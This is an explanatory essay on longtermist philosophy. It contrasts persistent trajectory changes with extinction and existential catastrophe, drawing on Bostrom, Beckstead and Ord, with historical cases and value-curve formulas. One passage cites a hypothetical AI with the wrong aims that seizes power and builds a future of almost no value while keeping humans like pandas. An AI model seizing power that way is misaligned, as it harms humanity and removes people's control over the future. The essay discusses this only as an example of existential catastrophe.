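# Persistent trajectory changes and how they differ from extinction and existential catastrophe

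## Extinction, existential catastrophe and the case for putting them first

A persistent trajectory change is an event or choice that alters how good the world is for most of civilisation's remaining time. The trajectory is how the world develops over time, including people's wealth, technologies and values, and how well things are going overall. The premature end of intelligent life would be the extreme case. Other changes could last as long but raise or lower the future's value by only a few per cent.

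The idea of persistent trajectory changes began as an amendment to an older argument. In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that anyone who wants to do the most good for humanity as a whole should give priority to reducing the risk of extinction and of other disasters that would ruin the future as thoroughly. Nick Beckstead (2013) replied in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that the same reasoning supports a concern with lasting changes in general. This section starts with Bostrom's argument, which relies on two ideas that may be new to some readers.

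### Expected value and the total view

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A small chance of a large benefit can therefore have a higher expected value than a smaller benefit that is certain. Suppose a rescue service has one helicopter. It can fly to a sinking ship, where it has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 people, or to a flooded village, where it will certainly save 60. Flying to the ship saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives in expectation, and flying to the village saves 60. By this measure the helicopter should go to the ship, even though it has a nine in ten chance of saving no one there.

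The total view compares outcomes with different numbers of people by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in each outcome. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the example of a world of 100 people, each at wellbeing level 10, which is as good as a world of 200 people, each at level 5, because both add up to 1,000. It follows that adding a person with a happy life makes the world better even if nobody already alive gains anything, and that people who might live a million years from now count as much as people alive today.

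Many philosophers reject the total view. The best-known objection is that it ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives. Some critics prefer a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. How bad extinction would be depends greatly on which of these two views we accept.

### Bostrom's definition and his four classes

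Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the better-known definition, a risk that threatens to end this life too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If either happens, the event is called an existential catastrophe.

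The word "permanent" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom therefore puts a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, among the "endurable" risks, although both would be extremely horrible. The word "drastic" excludes losses that last but are small.

The 2013 paper sorts existential risks into four classes, defined in terms of technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

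In human extinction, humanity dies out before it gets that far. For example, a terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms and then kills nearly everyone it infects, leaving too few survivors for the species to continue.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A nuclear war might destroy civilisation, and the survivors might never rebuild it. A stable world regime might permanently block further technology, or civilisation might collapse and recover over and over. Bostrom is cautious about these scenarios. Survivors would probably rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a collapse without recovery needs to explain what would stop them, such as the permanent loss of a critical resource.

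In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of what it could have achieved. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines replace biological minds and turn out to have no conscious experience. Such a world might be immensely wealthy and capable, but arguably no one would be there to enjoy the wealth. In another version, things start well, but humanity then splinters into factions that can never reunite, and they fight or compete until little of value is left.

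In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but then loses them permanently, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes this class for completeness but thinks it needs no separate attention in practice, because people today can influence what happens after maturity only by making sure humanity gets there in good condition.

Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a matter of fact, but judging whether it has realised its potential badly depends partly on what one thinks valuable. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of a future and still disagree over whether it was a catastrophe.

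### Where extinction and existential catastrophe part

Humanity can survive an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. Nobody need die early under such a regime, and it might rule many billions of people for as long as the Earth lasts. It would be a catastrophe because it would deprive people of the good lives they would otherwise have had. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an artificial intelligence with the wrong aims that takes power and builds a future of almost no value, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved the giant panda. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse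 of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia.

The human species might also disappear without any catastrophe. Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its biology. If our descendants evolved, or altered themselves, until they no longer belonged to our species, that could be a very good thing, and permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves extends the point to successors who are not our descendants, whether artificial minds or another animal species. From an impartial standpoint, their arrival need not be a disaster if they have the intelligence and capacity for wellbeing that made humans matter, a demanding condition that not every intelligent machine would meet.

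Whether extinction counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on when it happens. Intelligent life will end eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, the far-off state in which no usable energy remains. Bostrom would count it as an existential success if a civilisation reached that point after fulfilling a good part of its potential.

Extinction is the premature end of Earth-originating intelligent life, including any successors to humans. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Writers disagree about how much value must be lost for an event to qualify.

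They also disagree about whether extinction would be so terrible. Greaves notes that according to some theories of population ethics, the absence of future people is only slightly bad or not bad at all, and that some writers think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without humans. People who hold such views might still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe. Bostrom defines every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, but acknowledges that not every one would necessarily be bad.

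### The astronomical waste argument

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he considered the difference between the two wars very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and humanity would lose that future only if everyone died.

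Bostrom estimates that if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there will be at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, which he takes to hold about 10¹³ stars. If a mature civilisation could draw enough energy from each star to run 10⁴² computing operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support some 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then forgo about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans gives a smaller figure. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ of them, each second of delay would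 forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom says that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian (someone who wants to produce as much wellbeing as possible) should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even if a second's delay loses that much. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Such a delay removes a tiny part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe removes nearly all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

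He gives that figure without the working, but a crude model reproduces it. Let the usable future last *T* years and produce value at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years then loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the total. If a catastrophe would leave nothing, lowering its probability by *p* gains, in expectation, the fraction *p*. The two balance when

*d* = *p* × *T*.

If *T* is a billion years and *p* is one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years. By the same formula, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a hundred million. The result doesn't depend on the number of lives per second, so someone who finds the talk of star-powered computers absurd can still accept that safety matters more than speed, provided the future is long. The huge populations matter when comparing existential risk reduction with ordinary good works such as curing a disease.

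For a utilitarian who accepts the total view, then, reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, that value adds up across people, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. He thinks the conclusion still holds if one loosens the last two assumptions somewhat.

The 2003 paper's priority on safety depends heavily on counting people who do not exist yet, so replacing the total view with a person-affecting one weakens that priority more. Sudden extinction would then be bad chiefly because it would cut short the roughly six billion lives in progress when Bostrom wrote, by an average of 40 years each on his estimate. It would be comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, which are very important but not overriding. If some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a far better future, they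 also have a reason to want it soon, which must be weighed against safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to this standpoint to ask when to build machines far more intelligent than humans. Judging by the interests of existing people, who will otherwise die anyway, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

### Maxipok and the losses it leaves out

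Bostrom had already turned this priority into a slogan, Maxipok, in 2002. The rule is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion", since there are clearly other moral aims. It helps keep well-meaning people from scattering their efforts over projects that mainly feel good.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom remarks that under maximin we should all start partying, because every action leaves some small chance of doom and the rule requires us to plan as if doom were certain.

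Maxipok has an obvious gap as a guide to expected value, because it treats all okay outcomes as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, and extinction is worth zero, then refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and forming it has an expected value of 95. Someone following Maxipok would still have to form it.

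The 5% is a stipulation, and nobody knows whether real choices look like this. But the case relies only on assumptions that the astronomical waste argument already makes. In the crude model above, a permanent loss of 1% is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom observes that "persistent inefficiencies" add up to very large losses over so long a future, and that a temporary dip in welfare might be worth accepting for a slightly more efficient use of resources in the long run. His argument shows why delay matters little compared with the loss of nearly everything. It leaves open whether a loss of a few per cent that lasted as long should also be among the first priorities.

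## What makes a change to the world's trajectory persistent

A loss of a few per cent matters more the longer it lasts. If civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, a 5% loss that ends after a century removes about five billionths of the future's value, while a permanent 5% loss removes a twentieth. Beckstead's case for looking beyond existential risk therefore depends on the minority of changes that last.

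### Where the term comes from

Beckstead used the phrase "persistent trajectory changes" in a post of 27 May 2013. In his doctoral thesis of the same month, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), he also wrote of "very persistent trajectory changes" that are not existential catastrophes.

Beckstead emailed Bostrom the post in advance and printed his reply at the end. Bostrom uses the words "trajectory changes" in the reply but never calls them persistent, so the full phrase is Beckstead's. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord notes that both men had suggested treating civilisation's condition as a point in a space whose dimensions might include technology, coordination and wisdom. The trajectory is the path that the point traces. Ord's chapter is in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that improving the far future is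 a key moral priority.

Later writers have used different terms. *Beyond Existential Risk*, for instance, refers to "persistent path-dependence" as well as lock-in, in which a distribution of power or a set of values becomes effectively permanent.

### Three kinds of benefit

Beckstead suggests imagining the world's trajectory as a set of graphs with time along the bottom. One might show how rich people are, another how happy they are, and another how well things are going overall. Because the future may not be fixed in advance, he adds that "the" trajectory is shorthand for a range of possible trajectories, each with its own probability.

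He then separates three kinds of benefit an action can have. Proximate benefits are the fairly quick and predictable ones that people usually have in mind when they do good, such as a blind child being able to see after surgery. On the graphs, such a benefit is a tiny bump close to the present.

The cure may also speed up development. The child's school spends less on teaching her, her parents have more time, and she grows up to be a more productive worker. Her country's economy then reaches each stage of its growth very slightly sooner, so the world develops along the same path but a little faster.

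A trajectory change alters the shape of the world's path, though perhaps only slightly. Beckstead imagines people destroying a species of dolphin that everyone loved. The world would be a little worse forever, and no later progress along the old path would make up for the loss.

One action can bring all three kinds of benefit, and it isn't always easy to keep them apart. Faster technological progress meant that astronomers began tracking dangerous asteroids sooner, which slightly lowered the risk of extinction. Beckstead illustrates the point with a speculative calculation. Suppose that over the next hundred years there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. If humanity could get through the same period of development in 99 years, the chance of war might fall by a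 hundredth of its size. The risk of extinction would then fall by

1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁸.

Beckstead puts humanity's expected future at 10 billion years or more, so this tiny reduction in risk adds at least 100 years in expectation, far more than the one year gained by faster development. He acknowledges that an equally rough calculation could show faster progress raising the risk. In either case, the effect on the trajectory would be much larger than the effect on when development happens.

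### Path dependence and contingency

Beckstead links trajectory changes to path dependence, an idea from the social sciences. An arrangement is path-dependent when it could easily have been different, an earlier event determined the outcome, and switching is now hard. His example is the QWERTY keyboard. The letters could have gone in many other orders, but this one suited the makers of early typewriters. Many people then learned it, and people benefit from using the same keyboard as everyone else. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is full of such cases, in which courses of action "can be almost impossible to reverse" once introduced.

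The keyboard layout is path-dependent, but it is hardly a persistent trajectory change, because it makes little difference to how well anyone's life goes and will presumably disappear when people stop typing. Beckstead says he is interested in effects that last much longer than the standard examples of path dependence.

Beckstead also draws on historical contingency, which concerns whether something would have happened anyway. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. Edison therefore gave people electric light earlier, and he may have sped up development. Beckstead thinks much the same is probably true of computers, wheelbarrows and the printing press.

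By contrast, a particular group of men wrote the US Constitution, and they could easily have written something else. It still shapes what the American government does, and the country's legal system now makes it difficult to amend. Beckstead's other examples are the rise of Christianity and the writings of Karl Marx. The world might well have had a dominant religion without Jesus and Paul, but that religion would probably not have taught exactly the same morality.

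Even if an event is contingent, later generations might undo its effects. Beckstead generally expects that if people today could fix some future problem, people in the future could fix it too. But he says they might not if their values have changed so that they no longer see a problem, or if a bad standard has become so entrenched that replacing it is not worth the effort. Changed values seem more worrying over very long periods, because a rich civilisation with millions of years to spare would probably have the resources to replace a bad standard, but would have no reason to correct something it approves of.

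The examples show that a choice can outlive the people who made it. They are much weaker evidence about the far future, since the Constitution dates only from 1787 and Christianity is only about 2,000 years old. Beckstead thinks the far future is unlikely to inherit many of today's institutions exactly as they are.

### Three tests

A pseudonymous March 2022 essay on historical trajectory changes proposes three tests for identifying them. A trajectory change must be sticky, meaning that its effects last extremely long. It must not be inevitable, so bringing about something that would have happened a bit later anyway doesn't count. It must also be morally significant. The essay is listed on the *Trajectory change* page of the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

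The philosopher William MacAskill uses much the same three ideas in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, but he treats them as quantities. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, summarises the formula as an outcome's significance (the average value it adds) multiplied by its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have come about anyway). Suppose a reform adds 10 units of value a year and lasts 1,000 years. If nobody else would have made it, it is worth 10,000 units. If someone else would have made it a century later, it is worth only the 1,000 units from the first century, however long it survives afterwards.

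Stickiness rules out more than one might expect. Before the Industrial Revolution, better farming rarely made people richer for long. More food kept more children alive, and the population grew until the average person was about as poor as before. For the same reason, a war that killed a tenth of the population might do terrible harm without changing living standards a few generations later. The essay's author therefore looks for lasting changes in customs and moral rules. Indian vegetarianism is one candidate, and the Islamic ban on alcohol is another. (Someone who accepts the total view could still count the larger population as a lasting gain, provided that lives near subsistence were worth living.)

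Customs can also end quickly. The historian Fabian Drixler estimates that in eighteenth-century eastern Japan perhaps one life in three ended in infanticide, and each generation was smaller than the one before. Local governments then began paying poor parents to raise their children and requiring many women to report their pregnancies. By 1850 a typical couple in the region was raising four or five children. One reviewer thinks abortion accounts for the missing births, but even if so, behaviour changed just as fast.

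Inevitability is a problem for most improvements people might hope to make. Ord points out that a scientific discovery makes every later time better, but someone else would usually have made it before long, so the benefit of making it sooner is only temporary. One sign of inevitability is that the same thing happens repeatedly in places with little contact. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord concludes that it was bound to come. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so it may have been contingent. Saving something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art, is more likely to make a lasting difference, because nobody can save it once it is lost.

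Stickier changes tend to be less contingent. If strong economic or military pressures keep an institution in place, the same pressures would probably have produced it anyway, whereas another accident may remove an institution that exists only by accident. Path dependence can make a change both sticky and contingent, because several arrangements are possible at the start but whichever one comes first becomes hard to replace.

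### The Indian caste system

There is unusually good evidence that caste persists, because marriage patterns leave traces in people's genes. The geneticist David Reich found that caste groups living side by side in the same Indian village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do. In some of these groups, fewer than one marriage in a hundred can have been with an outsider over several thousand years. The idea of a caste hierarchy is also ancient. In a hymn from the *Rig Veda*, a collection from the second millennium BC, priests come from the mouth of a sacrificed god, warriors from his arms, farmers from his legs and labourers from his feet.

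However, genes show only whom people married. The contempt and poverty that low-caste people have suffered are well documented for recent history, but the evidence is thinner for ancient times, partly because few texts survive the Indian climate. The groups have certainly been separate for millennia, and the harm has probably lasted about as long.

Caste may be morally significant even if a hierarchy raises some people as much as it lowers others. The essay argues that status probably matters most to those who have least of it, so someone who rises from a despised position to an ordinary one gains more than someone who rises from an ordinary position to the top. If so, the pride of the high castes doesn't make up for the misery of the low ones.

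The author finds inevitability the hardest test for caste, but there are some reasons to think India could have escaped it. Competition between states doesn't seem to require caste, which wastes talent by assigning work according to birth. Related peoples who conquered ancient Persia, Greece and Rome seem to have set up weaker class systems, and none of those countries has anything comparable today. Islam may have helped end the Persian version, but it became firmly established in India only about five centuries after it conquered Persia, and by then caste may have been too entrenched to remove.

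These comparisons show that conquest alone did not make a lasting caste system inevitable. The author concedes that something particular to ancient Indian politics might still have made one almost certain. One reader commented that caste seemed to have formed gradually. If so, perhaps no single event or choice could have prevented it.

### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. Abolition clearly mattered morally, but it has so far lasted for much less time than caste. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and Brazil ended slavery only in 1888. MacAskill thinks slavery is unlikely to return. He may be right, but the Nazi and Soviet states both used forced labour on a huge scale in the twentieth century.

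Whether the change was inevitable is the hardest test for abolition too, and the question historians have argued about most. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that industrialisation was making slavery less profitable, so abolition ended an institution already in decline. Seymour Drescher challenged this in *Econocide* (1977), and few historians have defended the economic explanation of British abolition since. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), nearly all later scholars have had to ask whether slavery was doomed or would have continued for generations without the abolitionists. Most now at least imply that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

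MacAskill relies heavily on one of these historians, Christopher Leslie Brown, according to the introduction to an interview with Brown by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, MacAskill acknowledges the many acts of resistance by enslaved people but explains that he concentrates on events that are hard to explain because he wants to know whether abolition was contingent. Brown thinks it is clear why enslaved people resisted, so he asks why a group of people in Britain came together in the late 1780s to campaign against the slave trade. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, his broad answer is the American Revolution and its aftermath. If an organised movement depended on the outcome of a particular war, it might easily not have begun when it did.

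80,000 Hours adds an argument from the history of slavery. Greeks, Romans, Koreans and many others kept slaves, and in many of these societies some people questioned the practice, but a lasting campaign to abolish it succeeded only once. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several societies to have abolished slavery independently.

Ord uses the same kind of evidence for farming, but it is less convincing here. Farming could begin five times because the people who invented it lived far apart and knew nothing of one another. British abolitionism arose in a connected world and soon spread through it, so a second movement had little chance to develop independently. A single case also fits the view that abolition needed conditions, such as mass literacy or a free press, that Britain happened to reach early. The philosopher B.V.E. Hyde also objects, more broadly, that writers like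 MacAskill exaggerate what individuals can do and underestimate the economic, technological and institutional forces that make some outcomes very likely whoever is involved.

MacAskill's own claim is fairly cautious. In remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he calls abolition something that, "at least arguably, was significantly contingent".

Even if Brown is right about the 1780s, that isn't enough to show that the British campaign caused a persistent trajectory change. Suppose that without the campaign, slavery would have remained legal until 2100 and then ended permanently. The abolitionists would have spared an enormous number of people from slavery, which would be among the greatest achievements in history. But on Beckstead's scheme they would have sped up abolition, as Edison sped up the arrival of the light bulb. To have changed the trajectory, they must have prevented slavery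 from lasting for a large part of the future. Historians can say something about whether slavery would have survived for a few more generations, but it is much harder to see what evidence could show whether it would have survived for another 100,000 years.

### How long is long enough?

Ord calls a change "lasting" if its effect continues for at least a tenth of humanity's entire future. He admits that any precise cut-off is arbitrary, but this one shows how demanding the idea is. A typical species survives for about a million years, and ours is about 300,000 years old. If humanity lasts as long as a typical species, it has roughly 700,000 years left, and a lasting change must continue for 70,000 years. If humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, a lasting change must continue for 100 million years.

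No historical case can yet meet this standard. Even farming, which began some 12,000 years ago, is too recent. Abolition has lasted about 200 years, or 0.3% of the shorter requirement, and caste, if it is 4,000 years old, has lasted about 6%. Those 4,000 years would be a tenth of humanity's future, counted from when caste began, only if humanity died out within the next 36,000 years.

No social change has yet lasted long enough to meet the cut-off, though caste or abolition might continue to shape people's lives for long enough to do so. The case for persistent trajectory changes therefore has to rest on reasons to think that some future arrangement could last far longer than any has so far.

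## Measuring what a lasting change is worth

If some future arrangement could last that long, it would help to know how much good it would do and how that compares with a slightly better chance of avoiding extinction. To work this out, Ord takes a graph of how well things are going, much like Beckstead's, and gives it units so that one can add and subtract areas on it.

### The area under the curve

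The height of the curve at any moment is the value of humanity's existence at that moment, in units of value per year. For a classical utilitarian, the height would be all the happiness in the world that year minus all the suffering. The area under the curve, from now until humanity ends, is the value of the whole future. If humanity has *T* years left and the average height of the curve is *v̄*, the total value *V* is

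*V* = *v̄* × *T*.

Dividing this by the value of the present century shows how much may be at stake. If an ordinary year now is worth *v*₀, the century is worth about 100 × *v*₀, and the whole future is worth

(*v̄* / *v*₀) × (*T* / 100)

times as much. A future of a million years in which the average year is ten times as good as this one would be 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 times as valuable as the present century. Ord thinks it quite possible that each of the two factors is a billion or more.

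The method works with a theory of value only if it makes sense to add up value, at least roughly, and each bit of value belongs to a particular time. The total view and several of its rivals meet both conditions. A theory that ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives fails the second, because the value of a life today then depends on how well people live in every other period. The curve can also include the value of art, knowledge or the natural world, but it leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as rules that one must never break.

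Economists usually discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as the same benefit today, and a change that lasted a million years would be worth hardly more than one that lasted a few centuries. Ord does not discount. He accepts that there are good reasons for discounting money, since later generations may be richer and benefit less from each extra pound, but the curve already measures value. He also agrees with most moral philosophers that people matter equally whenever they live.

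### Four ways to change the curve

Nobody knows what the curve will look like, so Ord studies four changes simple enough that their value depends on only a few features of the curve. Two alter when things happen, and two alter how good things are.

An advancement moves the future curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every stage a fixed number of years sooner. A speed-up squeezes the curve sideways. With a 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so its lead keeps growing. Ord thinks the agricultural and industrial revolutions were probably speed-ups, though far larger than 1%.

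A gain lifts the curve by the same amount everywhere. Saving a species might be a gain, if its existence is worth a fixed amount each year regardless of how many people there are. An enhancement lifts the curve by the same percentage everywhere. Better moral values might be an enhancement, if they led every later generation to produce slightly better outcomes. Ord suspects that pure gains are fairly uncommon, because most improvements to people's lives would be worth more in a larger civilisation.

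In the table, *v*(*t*) is the height of the original curve at time *t*, *v*ₑ is its height at the end, and the end date stays the same.

| Change | New height at time *t* | Value of the change | What makes it worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by *d* years | *v*(*t* + *d*) | about (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d* | a better final period |
| Speed-up by a factor *s* | *v*(*s* × *t*) | about (*v*ₑ − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/*s*) × *T* | a better final period and a longer future |
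| Gain of *g* a year | *v*(*t*) + *g* | *g* × *T* | a longer future |
| Enhancement by a factor *k* | *k* × *v*(*t*) | (*k* − 1) × *v̄* × *T* | a better average and a longer future |

Each change has a harmful opposite. For example, the world government that made civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time would multiply the height of the curve by 0.95. The loss of Beckstead's dolphins would lower the curve by a fixed amount, provided their value did not grow with the number of people who loved them.

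### What an advancement is worth

The advancement is the surprising one, because it alters every moment of the future and yet its value has nothing to do with how long the future is. To see why, suppose humanity gets one year ahead and still ends on the same date. Cut the area under the curve into three pieces:

- *A* is the value of the coming year.
- *B* is the value of everything from a year from now until the end date.
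- *C* is the value of the extra year that would have followed if humanity had not ended then.

Without the advancement, humanity gets *A* + *B*. With it, humanity skips *A*, goes through *B* a year early and has time for *C*, so it gets *B* + *C*. The difference is *C* − *A*. Over a short period the curve is nearly flat, so each of these pieces is roughly a rectangle. For an advancement of *d* years, *A* is about *v*₀ × *d* and *C* is about *v*ₑ × *d*, which gives

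value of the advancement ≈ (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*.

Suppose a year is worth 10 units now, and that this soon rises to 100 and stays there until humanity ends in a million years. The whole future is then worth about 100 million units. Advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 10 units with one worth 100, adding 90 units. It would add the same amount if humanity lasted a billion years.

Treating the pieces as rectangles introduces little error. If value changes by less than 5% a year, the estimates of *A* and *C* are accurate to within 5% for an advancement of up to a year. Ord doubts that anyone could achieve an advancement of more than a year, since moving all of civilisation ahead by that much might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive for a year.

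Greaves and Tarsney (2023) reach a similar view of economic growth in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that faster growth could make people better off at every future time and so do enormous good over millions of years. Greaves and Tarsney reply that extra wealth seems to make little difference to wellbeing beyond a certain point, and that the Earth can support only so many people. Total welfare would then rise along an S-shaped curve and level off, and faster growth would make it level off sooner but no higher.

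They make an exception for settling space. The number of galaxies humanity could ever reach falls every year, so an earlier start could raise the final level as well as bring it about sooner. In Ord's terms, part of the benefit would then be an enhancement.

An advancement could also be temporary, lasting only until some later date, after which events follow their original schedule. Its value then depends on how good things are at that date rather than at the end. Ord says that Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste concerned this kind of advancement, in which people settle the galaxies sooner but the stars burn out when they would have anyway.

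### When progress also brings the end forward

The extra year *C* exists only if the end date doesn't change. If humanity also ends a year sooner, the advancement leaves only *B*, and humanity loses *A*. In the example, getting a year ahead would then subtract 10 units instead of adding 90. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

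Whether the end date moves depends on what ends humanity. Faster progress won't change when the sun burns out, an asteroid hits or a supervolcano erupts. But if humanity is going to destroy itself with some future weapon, faster progress will bring that weapon sooner. Humanity might also use up its resources sooner, or decline sooner because of its own bureaucracy. According to Ord, economic models often hide this problem by assuming that progress goes on for ever, so there is always more future to bring forward.

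He is not arguing that progress is bad, and his formulas suggest one way to defend it. Let *p* be the probability that the end date is fixed. The advancement gains (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d* with probability *p* and loses *v*₀ × *d* otherwise, so it is good in expectation if

*p* × *v*ₑ > *v*₀.

If humanity's last years will be ten times as good as the present, progress is worth advancing as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. Ord considers this a promising line of argument, though it relies on a guess about how good life will be at the end.

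Another defence is that progress may get humanity through a dangerous period faster. In Beckstead's calculation about nuclear war, fitting a century of development into 99 years removed a year's worth of danger. Bostrom calls this kind of danger a state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity remains in a dangerous condition. If the risk of extinction is one in 10,000 each year, then in the million-year example skipping a year saves about 10,000 units in expectation and loses 10. A transition risk, by contrast, comes from taking a particular step, such as inventing a certain weapon, and taking it sooner doesn't reduce the risk.

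The end date matters just as much for speed-ups. If a speed-up brings the end proportionately sooner, humanity has the same experiences but spends less time on each. A 1% speed-up of a million-year future would then lose about 9,900 years of average value. Gains and enhancements, as Ord defines them, don't change the end date.

### Comparison with existential risk

Ord models existential risk in a deliberately simple way. The whole of the near-term danger comes at the present moment, and if the catastrophe happens, the future is worth nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, so an 80% chance of survival, and some project would raise the chance of survival to 81%. The project multiplies the chance of survival by

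81 / 80 = 1.0125,

and it multiplies the expected value of the future by the same factor. An enhancement that made every moment of the future 1.25% better would be exactly as good. If a surviving future is worth 100, the safety project raises the expected value from 80 to 81. The enhancement makes a surviving future worth 101.25, and 80% of 101.25 is also 81.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) also treats expected value as roughly the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. Raising either factor by 1% has the same effect on expected value, so which one should take priority depends on which people can improve by the larger percentage.

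Adding a percentage point to the chance of survival raises expected value proportionally more in a more dangerous world. Going from 20% to 21% multiplies expected value by 1.05, while going from 99% to 100% multiplies it by only about 1.01. The world government looked like such a bad option because it eliminated a risk of only 1%.

Setting the value of the future after a catastrophe at zero is a fairly mild simplification. If a tenth of the value would remain, the safety project is worth 10% less than the formula gives.

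Advancements do much worse in this comparison. In the million-year example, the one-year advancement adds 90 units to a future worth 100 million, or about one part in a million. A safety project would match it by raising the chance of survival from 80% to about 80.0001%. Raising it to 81% would be worth about 14,000 times as much. Ord thinks a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival is much easier than moving all of civilisation a year ahead.

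The crude model of Bostrom's argument gave the same result because it was also based on the assumptions that the future is long and its end date is fixed. If other dangers would end humanity within 1,000 years even if it survived the present ones, a one-year advancement would be worth about one part in a thousand of the future's value. That would be as good as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.08%, which is much harder for a safety project to beat.

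The shape of the curve also makes some difference. If humanity spread through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time, and value might too. The final year would then be four times as good as the average one, and a one-year advancement would be worth about four parts in a million, which is still far less than the alternative.

Getting a year ahead could be worth more than the safety project only if value grew exponentially until the end. If value grew by 2% every year, being a year ahead would make every future moment 2% better, compared with 1.25% from the safety project. But after a million years of such growth, a year would be worth more than a year is worth now by a factor with over 8,000 digits. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially over very long periods, and physical limits make it hard to see how it could.

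A gain compares better in a long future because it adds its full amount every year. In the example, a gain of one unit a year adds a million units in total, the same as a 1% enhancement. The two would be equal in a future of any length, since the value of both grows in proportion to *T*. But if the average year were worth 10,000 units instead of 100, the enhancement would be worth a hundred times as much as the gain.

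### Improvements that would have come anyway

These formulas compare a world with the change to one that never gets it, so they overstate the value of a change that would have happened later anyway. In the million-year example, a reform that makes every year 1% better is worth a million units if nobody else would have introduced it. If others would have introduced it 200 years later, it is worth at most 1% × 100 × 200 = 200 units.

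If the reform also helps civilisation reach its later stages sooner, it has some of the value of an advancement, but that value does not grow with the length of the future either. An apparent speed-up can also turn out to be only an advancement. If humanity would have taken up farming eventually, the people who began it made a faster rate of progress start earlier, which is an advancement.

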